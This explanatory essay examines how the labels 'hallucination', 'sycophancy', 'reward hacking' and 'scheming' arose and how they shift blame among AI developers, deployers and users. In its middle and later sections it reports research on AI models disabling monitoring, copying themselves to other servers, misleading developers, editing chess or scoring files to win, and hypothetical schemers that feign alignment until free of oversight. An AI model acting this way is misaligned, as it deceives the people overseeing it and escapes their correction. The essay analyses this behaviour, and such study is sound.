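# How the names given to AI failures affect blame and policy

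## The four labels and the parties who can be blamed

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail in some ways that older software did not, and the people who describe these failures have mostly borrowed words from human life. A chatbot that invents a court case "hallucinates", and one that praises a hopeless business plan is "sycophantic". Researchers speak of "reward hacking" when a system collects points without doing its job, and of "scheming" when a system conceals a goal that its makers did not intend. The words have spread from research papers into news stories, company reports, court rulings and regulation. Critics say that describing a system as if it had a mind shifts blame from the company that built it to the machine or its user, and may also mislead lawmakers and researchers. Much of this criticism is about cause and effect, so evidence can help test it, but only once it is clear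 what the words refer to and who might deserve blame for what.

### Hallucination and sycophancy

A hallucination is a false or unsupported output that a model presents as if it were true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

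In pretraining, the first of two stages in building a language model, developers fit the model to a huge body of text, usually by having it predict each next word from the words before. The result is a statistical model of plausible text, which works well for spelling, because spelling follows patterns, and badly for birthdays, which follow none. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge statements as valid or invalid if used as a classifier. This sets a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, even when every date in the text is correct. The proof does not depend on next-word prediction, so the popular explanation that the model is "just autocomplete"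 does not account for this result.

Post-training then refines the model, often to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues think hallucination persists after this stage because of how the field scores models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that says "I don't know" when it is unsure. The four authors, three of whom were at OpenAI, place the fault in scoring rules that the whole field shares.

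Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or of the users' own interests. For example, a user asks a chatbot to check a sum, gets the right total, and objects that it looks too high. The chatbot then apologises and switches to a wrong figure. Training can encourage this because developers show people alternative answers, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the kind they prefer. If raters lean even slightly towards answers that agree with them, the adjustment will strengthen the model's tendency to agree, along with the other qualities they like.

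### Reward hacking

Training on ratings is one form of reinforcement learning, in which developers give a system a numerical reward for what it does and adjust it to earn more. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the developers wanted. The usual example is a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. They call what the designer really wants the true reward, and the imperfect stand-in that the system optimises the proxy. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that the policy can expect to earn. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

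$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable: raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) than by cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2), so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but leaves out the kitchen, it is unhackable as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If the robot can choose at random, this proxy is hackable too. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 on both measures, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and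 1 in true value.

The coin toss suggests the general result. A policy's expected return is the sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, weighted by the rewards. If two rewards rank policies differently and policies can mix actions in any proportion, there is nearly always a change to a policy that raises one return and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues show that over all such randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only in two uninteresting cases: it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant. With a finite list of policies, less trivial unhackable pairs always exist.

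This standard is conservative, as its authors concede, because it rules out any proxy whose optimisation could ever make things worse. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a baseline such as typical human driving, requires a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that baseline, and counts a policy as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than the baseline. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as the less strict one. A system can therefore game its score without counting as reward hacking, provided it does no worse than the baseline. Both definitions compare the true reward with a proxy that somebody had to choose, and neither mentions a motive.

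### Scheming

Scheming, by definition, involves goals and concealment. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) defines it as AI systems "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". Such a system has objectives that differ from those its developers intended, hides them from human oversight, and carries out multi-step plans instead of merely reacting. For example, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) might keep acquiring computing power to gain control while reporting each step as "improving efficiency". That description of the steps comes from the guideline for annotators in *SchemeArena* (2026), which narrows scheming to long-term goals of self-protection or gaining power.

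*Scheming in the wild* (2026) defines scheming more broadly, as any covert misalignment with the intentions or interests of either developers or deployers. This matters for blame because an agent that does what its developer intended while secretly working against the business that installed it is scheming under this definition, but not under the 2024 one.

All of these definitions combine several claims. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) lists three: the system has goals that diverge from those of humans, it has a propensity to pursue them autonomously, and it knows that they diverge and so uses subterfuge. An observer can record what an agent did and what it reported, but has to infer what it "knew". That inference is uncertain. For example, the *SchemeArena* guideline lists justifying an action as benign among the ways of hiding, though a sincere explanation could read the same.

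### Who can be responsible, and in what sense

Suppose a chatbot on a pharmacy's website gives a customer a made-up dose, and the customer takes it. The model generated the answer. The developer built and trained the model. The deployer, here the pharmacy, put it into a service. The user asked the question and acted on the answer. One company can be both developer and deployer, and either role can involve many people. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes a pipeline of designers, engineers, managers, researchers and data scientists, plus the outside firms whose ready-made models the pipeline reuses.

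Calling one of these parties responsible can mean different things. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, use the example of a scientist carrying a glass tube of toxin. A fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and colleagues die. She is causally responsible because she played a part in the events that killed them. If she drops the tube on purpose, she is morally responsible too, meaning other people would be justified in condemning or punishing her. Lauwaert and Oimann also recognise duties that come with a role, such as checking the tubes for cracks. Someone who neglects such a duty is also a candidate for moral blame.

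Legal liability concerns who must compensate the victim or bear a penalty. It often follows moral blame but doesn't have to. Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for some harms from AI, under which the party best placed to prevent the harm pays even if nobody proves fault. A pharmacy could then owe damages without having done anything wrong.

The model can be a cause, but Lauwaert and Oimann deny that it can at present be morally responsible, because there is no point in blaming something that blame cannot affect. They allow that moral practice may change. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) gives three conditions for human responsibility on which most accounts agree: a causal connection to the outcome, with some control over it; knowledge of the possible consequences; and freedom to act otherwise. In the pharmacy case, the developer,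 the pharmacy and the customer meet these conditions to different degrees. The developer knows that models invent facts but could not have predicted this dose. The pharmacy chose to install the chatbot but may not understand it. The customer knew the least and controlled only the last step.

Some philosophers conclude that nobody is left to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that as people lose the ability to control a machine's behaviour, it becomes less reasonable to hold them responsible for it. He called the result a "responsibility gap". Lauwaert and Oimann reply that autonomous systems need not produce such a gap. They also distinguish it from the problem of "many hands", where several people are responsible and it is hard to find out who did what. The pharmacy case seems to fit "many hands" better.

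None of this settles who will take the blame in practice. In a piece about automated systems, MIT Technology Review distinguished between who deserves the blame when an algorithm causes harm and who actually gets it. The complaint about labels is that they make people more likely to blame the wrong party.

### How wording might move blame

That complaint rests mainly on two features of language. One is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits, motives or experiences to something that is not human. *Anthropomorphism in AI* (Placani, 2024) treats it as a fallacy that distorts moral judgment. If people see a system as having a mind of its own, they can see it as acting intentionally and hold it responsible. They may then overlook the owners, developers and governments who also have duties. Placani places the distortion in the reasoning and says the resulting judgment may still be correct.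 The argument shows that blame could shift this way, but experiments are needed to measure how often and how far it does.

The other is agentive framing, wording that makes the AI system the doer of an action. "The AI recommended a dose" is agentive in this sense, while "the pharmacy published a dose that its software generated" makes the pharmacy the doer. The two features often occur together, but either can appear without the other. "The brakes killed the driver" is agentive without implying that brakes have a mind, while "the report contained three hallucinations" uses a mental word without mentioning the AI. An experiment that changes both features at once can't show which of them mattered.

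In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum, a professor of information science, described four barriers to accountability in a computerised society: responsibility spread across many hands, the treatment of "bugs" as natural hazards, the use of the computer as a scapegoat, and software companies that own their products without accepting liability for them. Cooper and colleagues, Nissenbaum among them, revisited the list about 25 years later. On this argument, blaming a computer is like blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helped cause the injury but intended nothing, and once people have one explanation for an injury, they tend to underestimate what humans contributed. Machine learning gives the excuse about bugs a new form, because engineers who promised a tumour detector with 94% accuracy can describe every missed tumour as part of the expected 6%. But Cooper and colleagues point out that many researchers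 worked to correct discriminatory outputs when they could have dismissed them as inherent to the technology.

Blame can also fall on a human operator who had little control, while the technology keeps its reputation. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made errors, but their control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, coverage soon focused on the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had misrecognised the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off whenever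 Uber's system was driving.

Elish observes that the label "human error" generally refers to operators and leaves out the humans who designed the system. Rules can also create a crumple zone. In aviation, federal rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and certification treats an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Under those rules the pilot would be blamed whatever words the newspapers used. In a contrasting case that Elish describes, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. A *New York Times* headline blamed a "Computer Mistake", but the manufacturer still faced numerous lawsuits.

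### The chain from label to consequence

The critics' combined argument is that as a label spreads, it leads readers to blame the developer less for a failure and the machine or user more, and that these judgments then change what journalists, courts, lawmakers and researchers do. Elish states a general version, in which media accounts shape people's sense of who is responsible, that sense influences formal accountability, and metaphors affect how courts interpret a new technology. A newsletter essay, Untangled's *AI isn't "hallucinating." We are*, applies Nissenbaum and Elish to the label "hallucinating" and argues that the word now serves as a stopgap for whoever ought to be accountable. Its main example is a false claim by Google's chatbot Bard that Pete Buttigieg had won the presidency in 2020. The essay offers no evidence that anyone judged Google more leniently because of the word.

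Different kinds of evidence bear on different links. Conceptual argument can show what a label implies, and so which way it should shift blame, but not whether readers' judgments actually shift. Word histories and counts of news stories can show that a label spread and whether the sentences around it leave out companies, but not how those sentences affected readers. The best test of that is a controlled experiment that describes the same failure to people in different words and asks whom they blame, though answering a survey differs from ruling on a case or writing a law. Company documents show whether a developer uses a label instead of explaining its own decisions or alongside an explanation. Rulings, the operative text of laws (the part that creates duties) and records of what researchers study and funders pay for are evidence about the end of the chain, where it is hard to show that the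 label caused the outcome. A judge who calls an invented case a "hallucination" and fines the lawyer who filed it might have imposed the same fine after calling it a "fabrication".

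## How the four labels entered use

Much of the criticism reflects a suspicion that somebody chose these words because they were convenient, but their history is more complicated. Naomi Klein's 2023 essay *AI Machines Aren't "Hallucinating." But Their Makers Are* argues that the people who build and promote generative AI settled on a word that admits their machines' errors while feeding the industry's favourite myth about them. Researchers were already writing about "hallucination" forty years before ChatGPT, some to criticise a program and others to advertise one. "Sycophant" and "schemer" entered the field through a story about a child hiring a chief executive, and "reward hacking" became a standard term through a paper about bad design. All four terms now cover things that those early users did not have in mind.

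### Hallucination as a fault and as a technique

In his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, submitted in December 1982, Tait described a program that summarised short texts using large sets of predictions about what a text on a given topic would probably contain. An older program, FRUMP, also used expectations, but Tait thought it relied on them too much. A program with predictions about earthquakes might, for instance, summarise a story that a scandal shook Rome as a report of an earthquake there. Tait called this problem "the hallucination of matches", because FRUMP had in effect seen a text that fitted its expectations, "regardless of what the input text actually says". Pearson (2024) quotes the passage in *Why “Hallucination”?* and knows of no earlier use of the word in computing.

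Tait's main complaint was that FRUMP gave no warning when it completely misread a text. He could not call such a system robust, and wrote that it would probably be better for it to produce no analysis and indicate that it could not process the text. Kalai and colleagues made much the same complaint in 2025 about benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know". The label did not protect FRUMP's designers from blame, since Tait used it to criticise their design and argue for his own.

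Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, used "hallucination" for something he was trying to achieve. Fingerprint systems match prints by small features, mostly the points where a ridge ends or branches. Sweat pores and other noise create many false features, so a computer has to clean up the image first. Mjolsness planned to do this with a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. He would first get the network to turn random input into plausible, clean fingerprint patterns, a stage he called "hallucination", and then modify it so that a noisy real print produced a similar clean one. The first stage was meant to give the network the right "vocabulary" of outputs before he tied those outputs to real inputs.

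He never got a satisfactory two-dimensional version to work. He also told readers not to take his biological vocabulary literally, calling any resemblance between his equations and the dynamics of real neurons "a historical coincidence".

The best-known early use is in image enhancement. Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, a conference paper that followed a 1999 report of the same name, wanted to enlarge the tiny faces that surveillance cameras record. Their method could turn an image of 12 by 16 pixels into one of 96 by 128, which has 64 times as many pixels. The extra detail came from photographs of other people. For each point in the picture, the algorithm found the training face that looked most similar there at low resolution and copied how its brightness changed at that point. It then looked for the large image $G_0$ that best fitted both this borrowed detail and the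 small image $G_k$ from the camera:

$$\arg\min_{G_0}\big(-\ln \Pr[G_k \mid G_0]\;-\;\ln \Pr[G_0]\big).$$

The first term penalises any enlarged image that, when shrunk, does not roughly match what the camera recorded. The second penalises any that departs from the detail predicted from the training faces. "The additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated", they wrote, pleased with the result. The enlarged faces had eyebrows and lips that were barely present in the input. With enough training examples, the algorithm beat a standard method of enlargement on nearly all of 100 test faces, but it did worse than that method on miscellaneous images, mostly outdoor scenes.

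Baker and Kanade acknowledged that the process added no new information. They still listed as a benefit that a person asked whether they had seen the face before would be much more confident after looking at the enlarged version. Confidence without new information is close to what people now complain about in chatbots. But the enlarged faces were often accurate, and the software's users had asked it to fill in the gaps.

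This approving sense survived. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Face Video Hallucination*, which presents work from 2004, reports that using consistencies in space and time can make "hallucinated videos" more stable and accurate. In all these early cases, a program used expectations to supply something its input lacked. Tait objected because FRUMP's expectations had overridden the text. The image researchers wanted expectations to fill in missing detail, so they used the word as a compliment, or at least neutrally.

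### From stray translations to any false statement

Andrej Karpathy used "hallucinate" more casually in a blog post of 21 May 2015, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*. He had trained small networks to predict the next character in Shakespeare, Wikipedia and Linux source code, and he posted samples of their output. One imitation Wikipedia article contained a Yahoo web address that did not exist, and he wrote that "the model just hallucinated it". He captioned a page of fake mathematics "More hallucinated algebraic geometry". Elsewhere in the post he said that a model "completely makes up" a timestamp, so "hallucinate" was not yet a technical term for him. The invented address was also not really a failure, because he had asked for an imitation and the whole article was invented.

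Karpathy was a doctoral student at Stanford when he wrote this post, and he had no chatbot of his own to protect from criticism. OpenAI was founded seven months later, in December 2015. Ben Zimmer, who writes about language for *The Wall Street Journal*, later traced the AI sense to the post and described Karpathy as a founding member of OpenAI, which makes the word look like a company's invention.

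Zimmer's other early source did come from people working with Google. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) studied translation software already in wide use that occasionally produced sentences with no connection to the original. They called these outputs "highly pathological" and "completely untethered from the source material". They developed a way to provoke them and found that one method of adding altered examples to the training data made them much rarer. They defined hallucination narrowly, as a translation that had lost all contact with the source, so rendering "river bank" as a financial institution would count only as a mistranslation.

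Pearson points to a passage in which the 2018 researchers worry that even occasional hallucinations could make users lose trust in a system or feel confident in a very wrong translation. He notes that lost trust comes first in the sentence, which a suspicious reader could take as a commercial concern. It may have been, but a team that wanted to make its product's errors sound harmless probably would not have called them "pathological".

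The word "hallucination" soon lost its precision. In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) gathered 333 definitions from work published between 2013 and October 2023 and found no agreed meaning. Some translation researchers used the word for fluent text that was irrelevant to the source. Researchers on automatic summarising used it for summaries that were inconsistent with the document, and computer vision researchers had begun to use it for objects that a program detected where there were none. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions from outside computer science until ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, after which writers in other fields, including medicine, began to supply their own.

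The 2018 researchers used "hallucination" only for departures from a source. With chatbots, the term also came to cover false statements about the world. Anyone can check a translation or a summary against its source, but a chatbot answering a question about history has no source document, so its answer has to be checked against the facts. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the two senses separate names. A "closed-domain" hallucination adds something that was not in the text the model was told to use, while an "open-domain" hallucination is a confident false statement about the world that does not refer to any particular input.

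In January 2023 *The New York Times* explained that AI researchers used "hallucination" for the untruths that chatbots generate, such as the claim that Mark Twain's jumping frog could talk. A puzzled reader then wrote to Grammarphobia, a blog about English usage, to say that the chatbot seemed to be lying, not hallucinating. The blog's reply, *Can a chatbot hallucinate?*, pointed out that the AI sense is closer to the original English one than it looks. In the 1500s to "hallucinate" was to blunder or be mistaken, and for a few decades in the 1600s it could also mean to deceive. The sense of perceiving something that is not there is first recorded in 1646. This history does little to answer the critics, since few people in 2023 would have had the 16th-century meaning in mind.

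The blog noted that no standard dictionary had yet recorded the chatbot sense. In November 2023 Cambridge English announced that the Cambridge Dictionary had added it and had made "hallucinate" its word of the year. Under the new definition, an AI hallucinates when "it produces false information". This drops the earlier reference to a source and doesn't mention confidence or plausibility. A chatbot that repeats a common misconception from its training text is hallucinating by this standard, although it would not have been by the standard of 2018.

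Dictionary.com picked the same word. Its definition, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *‘Hallucinate’ Is Dictionary.com’s Word of the Year for 2023* (2023), covers falsehoods that a system generates "contrary to the intent of the user" and presents as fact. Neither dictionary mentions a developer, but this omission deserves little weight because definitions of faults don't usually mention who made the faulty thing.

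Cambridge's announcement is more revealing than its definition. In it, Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge, said the choice of verb reflected a change in perception: "the AI, not the user, is the one 'hallucinating.'" He explained that people normally think of misinformation as a human product, whereas this verb implies an agent that has lost touch with reality. He did not think it showed that many people believed AI to be sentient. Shevlin contrasted the AI with the user, not the company. Wendalyn Nichols, the dictionary's publishing manager, also focused on users, saying that hallucinations were a reminder to think critically when using these tools. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are mentioned mainly as places where engineers are working on a fix. The announcement is only a press release, but it distributes responsibility much as the critics would predict.

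### Why the word was coined and why it stayed

Pearson, who teaches science fiction and media studies, found Klein's essay so satisfying that he suspected himself of confirmation bias. But he thinks she and other critics on the left infer, without noticing, that the word's usefulness for mystifying AI helps explain why researchers adopted it. He objects that this would have required remarkable foresight and cynicism from people who were working on text parsers and fingerprints in the 1980s. He concludes that researchers coined the term several times for their own reasons, and that promoters later found it already available.

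Pearson is clearly right that the industry did not invent "hallucination" to excuse chatbots, since the term appears in a 1982 thesis. But Klein, as he quotes her, wrote that the "architects and boosters" of generative AI had "settled on" the term, and a company can settle on a word that somebody else invented. Pearson also grants that the term has been a boon for hucksters. Its earlier use does not explain why companies were still using it in 2023, when they could have called the same outputs errors.

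OpenAI used the term "hallucinations" in its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, two months before Klein's essay, even though it knew of the objection. It acknowledged in a footnote that the term may suggest anthropomorphism, and that this can lead to harms or to wrong ideas about how the model learns.

OpenAI gave no reason in the footnote for keeping the word. It may have done so because researchers already knew the term, because a new one would have confused readers, or because it sounded better than "errors". The surrounding text doesn't settle the question, but it doesn't play the problem down. OpenAI warned there that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust a model that is right about the things they know. It also reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding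 open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. By then a company could measure hallucinations and advertise its progress in reducing them, which is a reason to keep the term whatever its connotations.

Maleki and colleagues add a little evidence about who spread the term. They looked at some popular articles on hallucination from the time and found mainly interviews with the heads of large technology companies, who discussed how they would prevent it. Executives therefore helped bring the term to the public, but nobody in this dispute has produced an internal memo or an interview that shows what they were thinking when they used it.

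A later version of the charge leaves out motive. According to an undated article from United Nations University, the metaphor "lets developers and companies off the hook" by subtly moving the blame to an AI that is not sentient. This claim is about how the word affects readers, so its truth does not depend on why companies adopted the word, and the word's history cannot test it.

Pearson wants to recover the older meaning from image processing, in which everything the system produces is hallucinated, whether or not it is right. He thinks this would help people see chatbot output as "bullshit", meaning speech that is indifferent to truth. But his account of the older research goes too far. Baker and Kanade cared about truth, since they penalised any enlarged face that did not match the camera's image and scored their results against the real photograph.

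No other term has yet replaced "hallucination". The University of Potsdam's *Towards a critical examination of the term hallucination* (2025) announced a paper in which Annette Gerstenberg treats the word as misleading, potentially stigmatising and typical of an early stage in a new field's terminology. More than a year later, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it as the common name for these errors.

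### Saints, Sycophants and Schemers

"Sycophancy" and "scheming" have a shorter history, much of which traces back to Ajeya Cotra's 2021 essay *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, a guest post on the blog Cold Takes. Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended. Cotra asked readers to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child has no references or trusted adviser and can judge the candidates only by what they do in an interview or a work trial.

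Three kinds of people apply. Saints want to help the child. Sycophants will do whatever keeps the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the child's instructions. Schemers want control of the company so they can pursue their own agenda. All three can pass the interview, and they may behave the same way for a while. The child stands for the person training a powerful model, and the hiring process stands for the training.

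Cotra's "Sycophant" is a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval, which it can do without agreeing with anyone's opinions. It is far more alarming than the flattering chatbots the word now brings to mind. If it gives financial advice, it may put clients into Ponzi schemes because the returns look wonderful. If it develops vaccines, it may secretly release pathogens so that it can quickly supply the cure. It may also tamper with the cameras people use to check on it.

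She explained Schemers using the example of a model being trained to design drugs. Early on, learning more physics and chemistry nearly always helps it design better drugs, so training gives it a drive to understand those subjects instead of a drive to please people. As it becomes more capable, it works out that it is a model in training and what its trainers want. It then realises that the trainers will change it if it shows its real goal, so it behaves exactly like a Saint and seeks their approval until it is out of their control.

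Cotra was describing possible future models and did not claim to have found a Schemer. She put "motivations" in quotation marks when she first applied the word to models, and she reported that optimists found the analogy too anthropomorphic. Unlike most later uses of these words, her story includes the people who train the model. But it portrays them as a child in a situation they can't handle, which is a lenient way to portray a company that decides to build something it cannot check.

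### From types of model to kinds of behaviour

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) used "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to give the answer a user would be expected to prefer. In its tests, a fictional user gave a short biography, which might show that the user was a liberal or a conservative, and then asked a question on which people with such views tend to disagree. Larger models more often gave the answer that matched the user's apparent views. Researchers could observe this tendency by changing the biography and checking whether the answer changed, without having to decide whether the model was seeking approval.

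Sharma and colleagues applied the word "sycophancy" to a slightly wider range of behaviour in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They tested five AI assistants on ordinary written answers as well as multiple choice. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, gave up correct answers when the user questioned them, and repeated users' mistakes about who had written a poem. They also examined the human ratings that developers use in training, and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. "Sycophancy" had come to describe a habit of the model, but this research attributed a good part of that habit to how developers trained it.

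The word "sycophancy" reached the general public in spring 2025, when users complained that an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model praised almost anything they told it. OpenAI withdrew the update and used the word in its own account of what had gone wrong. Public attention shifted the meaning towards tone. Perez and colleagues had tested whether a model changed its answers to suit the user, but people now called a chatbot sycophantic for gushing, or for encouraging someone in a bad decision, even if it had said nothing false. A chatbot that is sycophantic in this sense is much less dangerous than Cotra's Sycophant and much more common.

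The meaning of "scheming" first became narrower. In the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reserved the word for a model that does well in training because it expects this to help it, or other AI systems, gain power later. Lying to a user does not meet this definition, and neither does seeking a high score for its own sake. Carlsmith needed the strict definition because he was asking whether ordinary training would produce such models, which were still hypothetical. He put the probability at about 25%, given training methods like those of the time and models that are goal-directed and sophisticated enough to scheme.

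Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, relaxed the definition of scheming to run experiments. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), its researchers wrote a goal into the model's instructions, for example to promote renewable energy at all costs. They then let the model come across documents showing that the people in charge wanted something else or planned to replace the model. Five models from four companies proved capable of scheming in these conditions. Some tried to disable the monitoring, or to copy what they took to be their own files to another server, and then misled the developers about it. "In-context" in the title signals that the researchers supplied the goal, whereas Cotra and Carlsmith worried that a model would acquire a hidden goal in training. Some news reports left out this qualification.

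In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI tested a training method meant to reduce scheming. They counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. In OpenAI's o3 model, the method cut the rate from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers said they were using covert actions as a proxy for scheming. Even so, a model that conceals a botched task now counts toward a statistic about scheming, although Carlsmith's definition would require it to be seeking power. Definitions published in 2026 still differ. The one in *Scheming in the wild* is even broader, while the one in *SchemeArena* is closer to Carlsmith's.

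### From reward hacking to "cheating"

Researchers had long collected stories of programs that found absurd ways to score well. Amodei, Olah and colleagues made "reward hacking" a standard name for the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which listed it among five practical research problems. In their running example, a cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing any mess might switch off its camera or cover the mess with something it cannot see through. The paper classed such failures as accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It also considered a program that finds a bug in the code that calculates its reward. From the program's point of view, they observed, the bug is simply part of how its environment works, and exploiting it is as valid as any other strategy. Their account does not require the program to know that it is doing wrong, although the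 word "hacking" may suggest that it does.

Four years later, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, put the emphasis on the instructions. In *Specification gaming*, they defined the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected about 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. In another, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

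Krakovna and colleagues blamed such behaviour on "misspecification of the intended task, rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm" (RL is reinforcement learning). They even thought it was a good sign from an algorithm designer's perspective, because a program that finds loopholes is good at finding solutions. The same inventiveness produced Move 37, which astonished experts when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. They placed Move 37 and the flipped Lego block on a single spectrum and said that there was no objective way to tell a brilliant solution from a degenerate one. The difference is whether the designer likes the result. The tone of their post is amused and even admiring, and they ask the people who write the specifications to do better.

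The label overlapped with the others. In one example from the post, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead hovered between the object and the camera, so the human judge thought it had succeeded. DeepMind's team classified this as specification gaming. A model that did this to win the judge's approval would be a Sycophant by Cotra's definition, but few people would call it sycophantic today because it doesn't flatter anyone.

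In the post, Krakovna and colleagues also compared specification gaming to a student who copies someone else's homework to get the right answers. The comparison hinted at the next label, since most people would call this cheating and would blame the student before blaming whoever set the homework.

In 2025 "cheating" became a common name for the behaviour, as researchers gave models more freedom to act on computers. That February, Palisade Research published *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, which reported that some models told to win at chess against a strong program had edited the file that recorded the position of the pieces. *Time* ran the story under the headline "When AI Thinks It Will Lose, It Sometimes Cheats, Study Finds". The headline suggests misconduct by the model, whereas the paper's title refers to a badly specified task.

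Researchers as well as headline writers contributed to the change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used both words in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report on agents that write and run code. Some of the agents had altered the code that scored them. In one case, o3 was asked to write a faster program but instead found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated. When METR asked o3 ten times whether behaviour of this kind was in line with the user's intentions, it answered no every time. The program that steered a boat in circles in a video game could not have answered the question. Without concluding that o3 felt guilt, METR argued that a lack of understanding could no longer explain the behaviour. That argument is a better reason for saying "cheating" than anyone had in 2016.

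By October 2025, researchers were measuring how often agents "cheated". *ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, altered coding tasks so that the automatic tests contradicted the written instructions. An agent could pass only by violating the instructions, and the paper called the share of passes the "cheating rate". The word has a clear meaning here because the researchers created the conflict on purpose and wanted the agent to follow the instructions. On an ordinary job, a programmer might write a faulty test by accident, and an agent might pass it by violating the instructions. Krakovna and colleagues would have called that specification gaming and told the programmer to fix the test.

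## Arguments about what each label implies

A programmer who hears that an agent "cheated" will look for the fault in the agent, while one who hears of "specification gaming" may look at the instructions. Critics have made such arguments about all four labels, and several have proposed replacements. These arguments are less decisive than they first look, even before anyone tests them on readers, because most of the replacements also come from human life and some lead readers towards blaming somebody other than the developer.

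### Hallucination and "bullshit"

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) object in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that "hallucination" presents a false statement as a misperception by a system that is trying to represent the world. Their Scientific American article, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, illustrates the point with Macbeth, who sees a dagger because his usually reliable eyesight has failed him. A language model has no eyesight, and it produces text in the same way whether the result is true or false. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* similarly objects that the word implies a defect when the AI is acting as designed.

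"Bullshit" here is a technical term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished bullshitters, who do not much care what is true, from liars, who have a view about what is true and try to hide it. Hicks and colleagues call bullshit "soft" when the speaker has no concern for the truth, and "hard" when the speaker also tries to mislead the audience about their aims. They are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit. They suggest more tentatively that it produces hard bullshit, because its designers built it to seem concerned with truth. Under either definition, ChatGPT is bullshitting even when its answers are correct.

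This argument needs more than the fact that a chatbot cannot care about the truth. A thermometer cannot care either, but nobody calls its readings bullshit, because its makers built it to be accurate. The charge therefore depends on what developers build and train chatbots to do. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, argues that models can bullshit by answering factual questions without first assessing whether the answer is true, but that they need not do so with suitable guardrails. Developers already train chatbots partly for accuracy, so "indifferent to the truth" fits a model that has only been pretrained better than a finished chatbot, although benchmarks that reward guessing work against this training.

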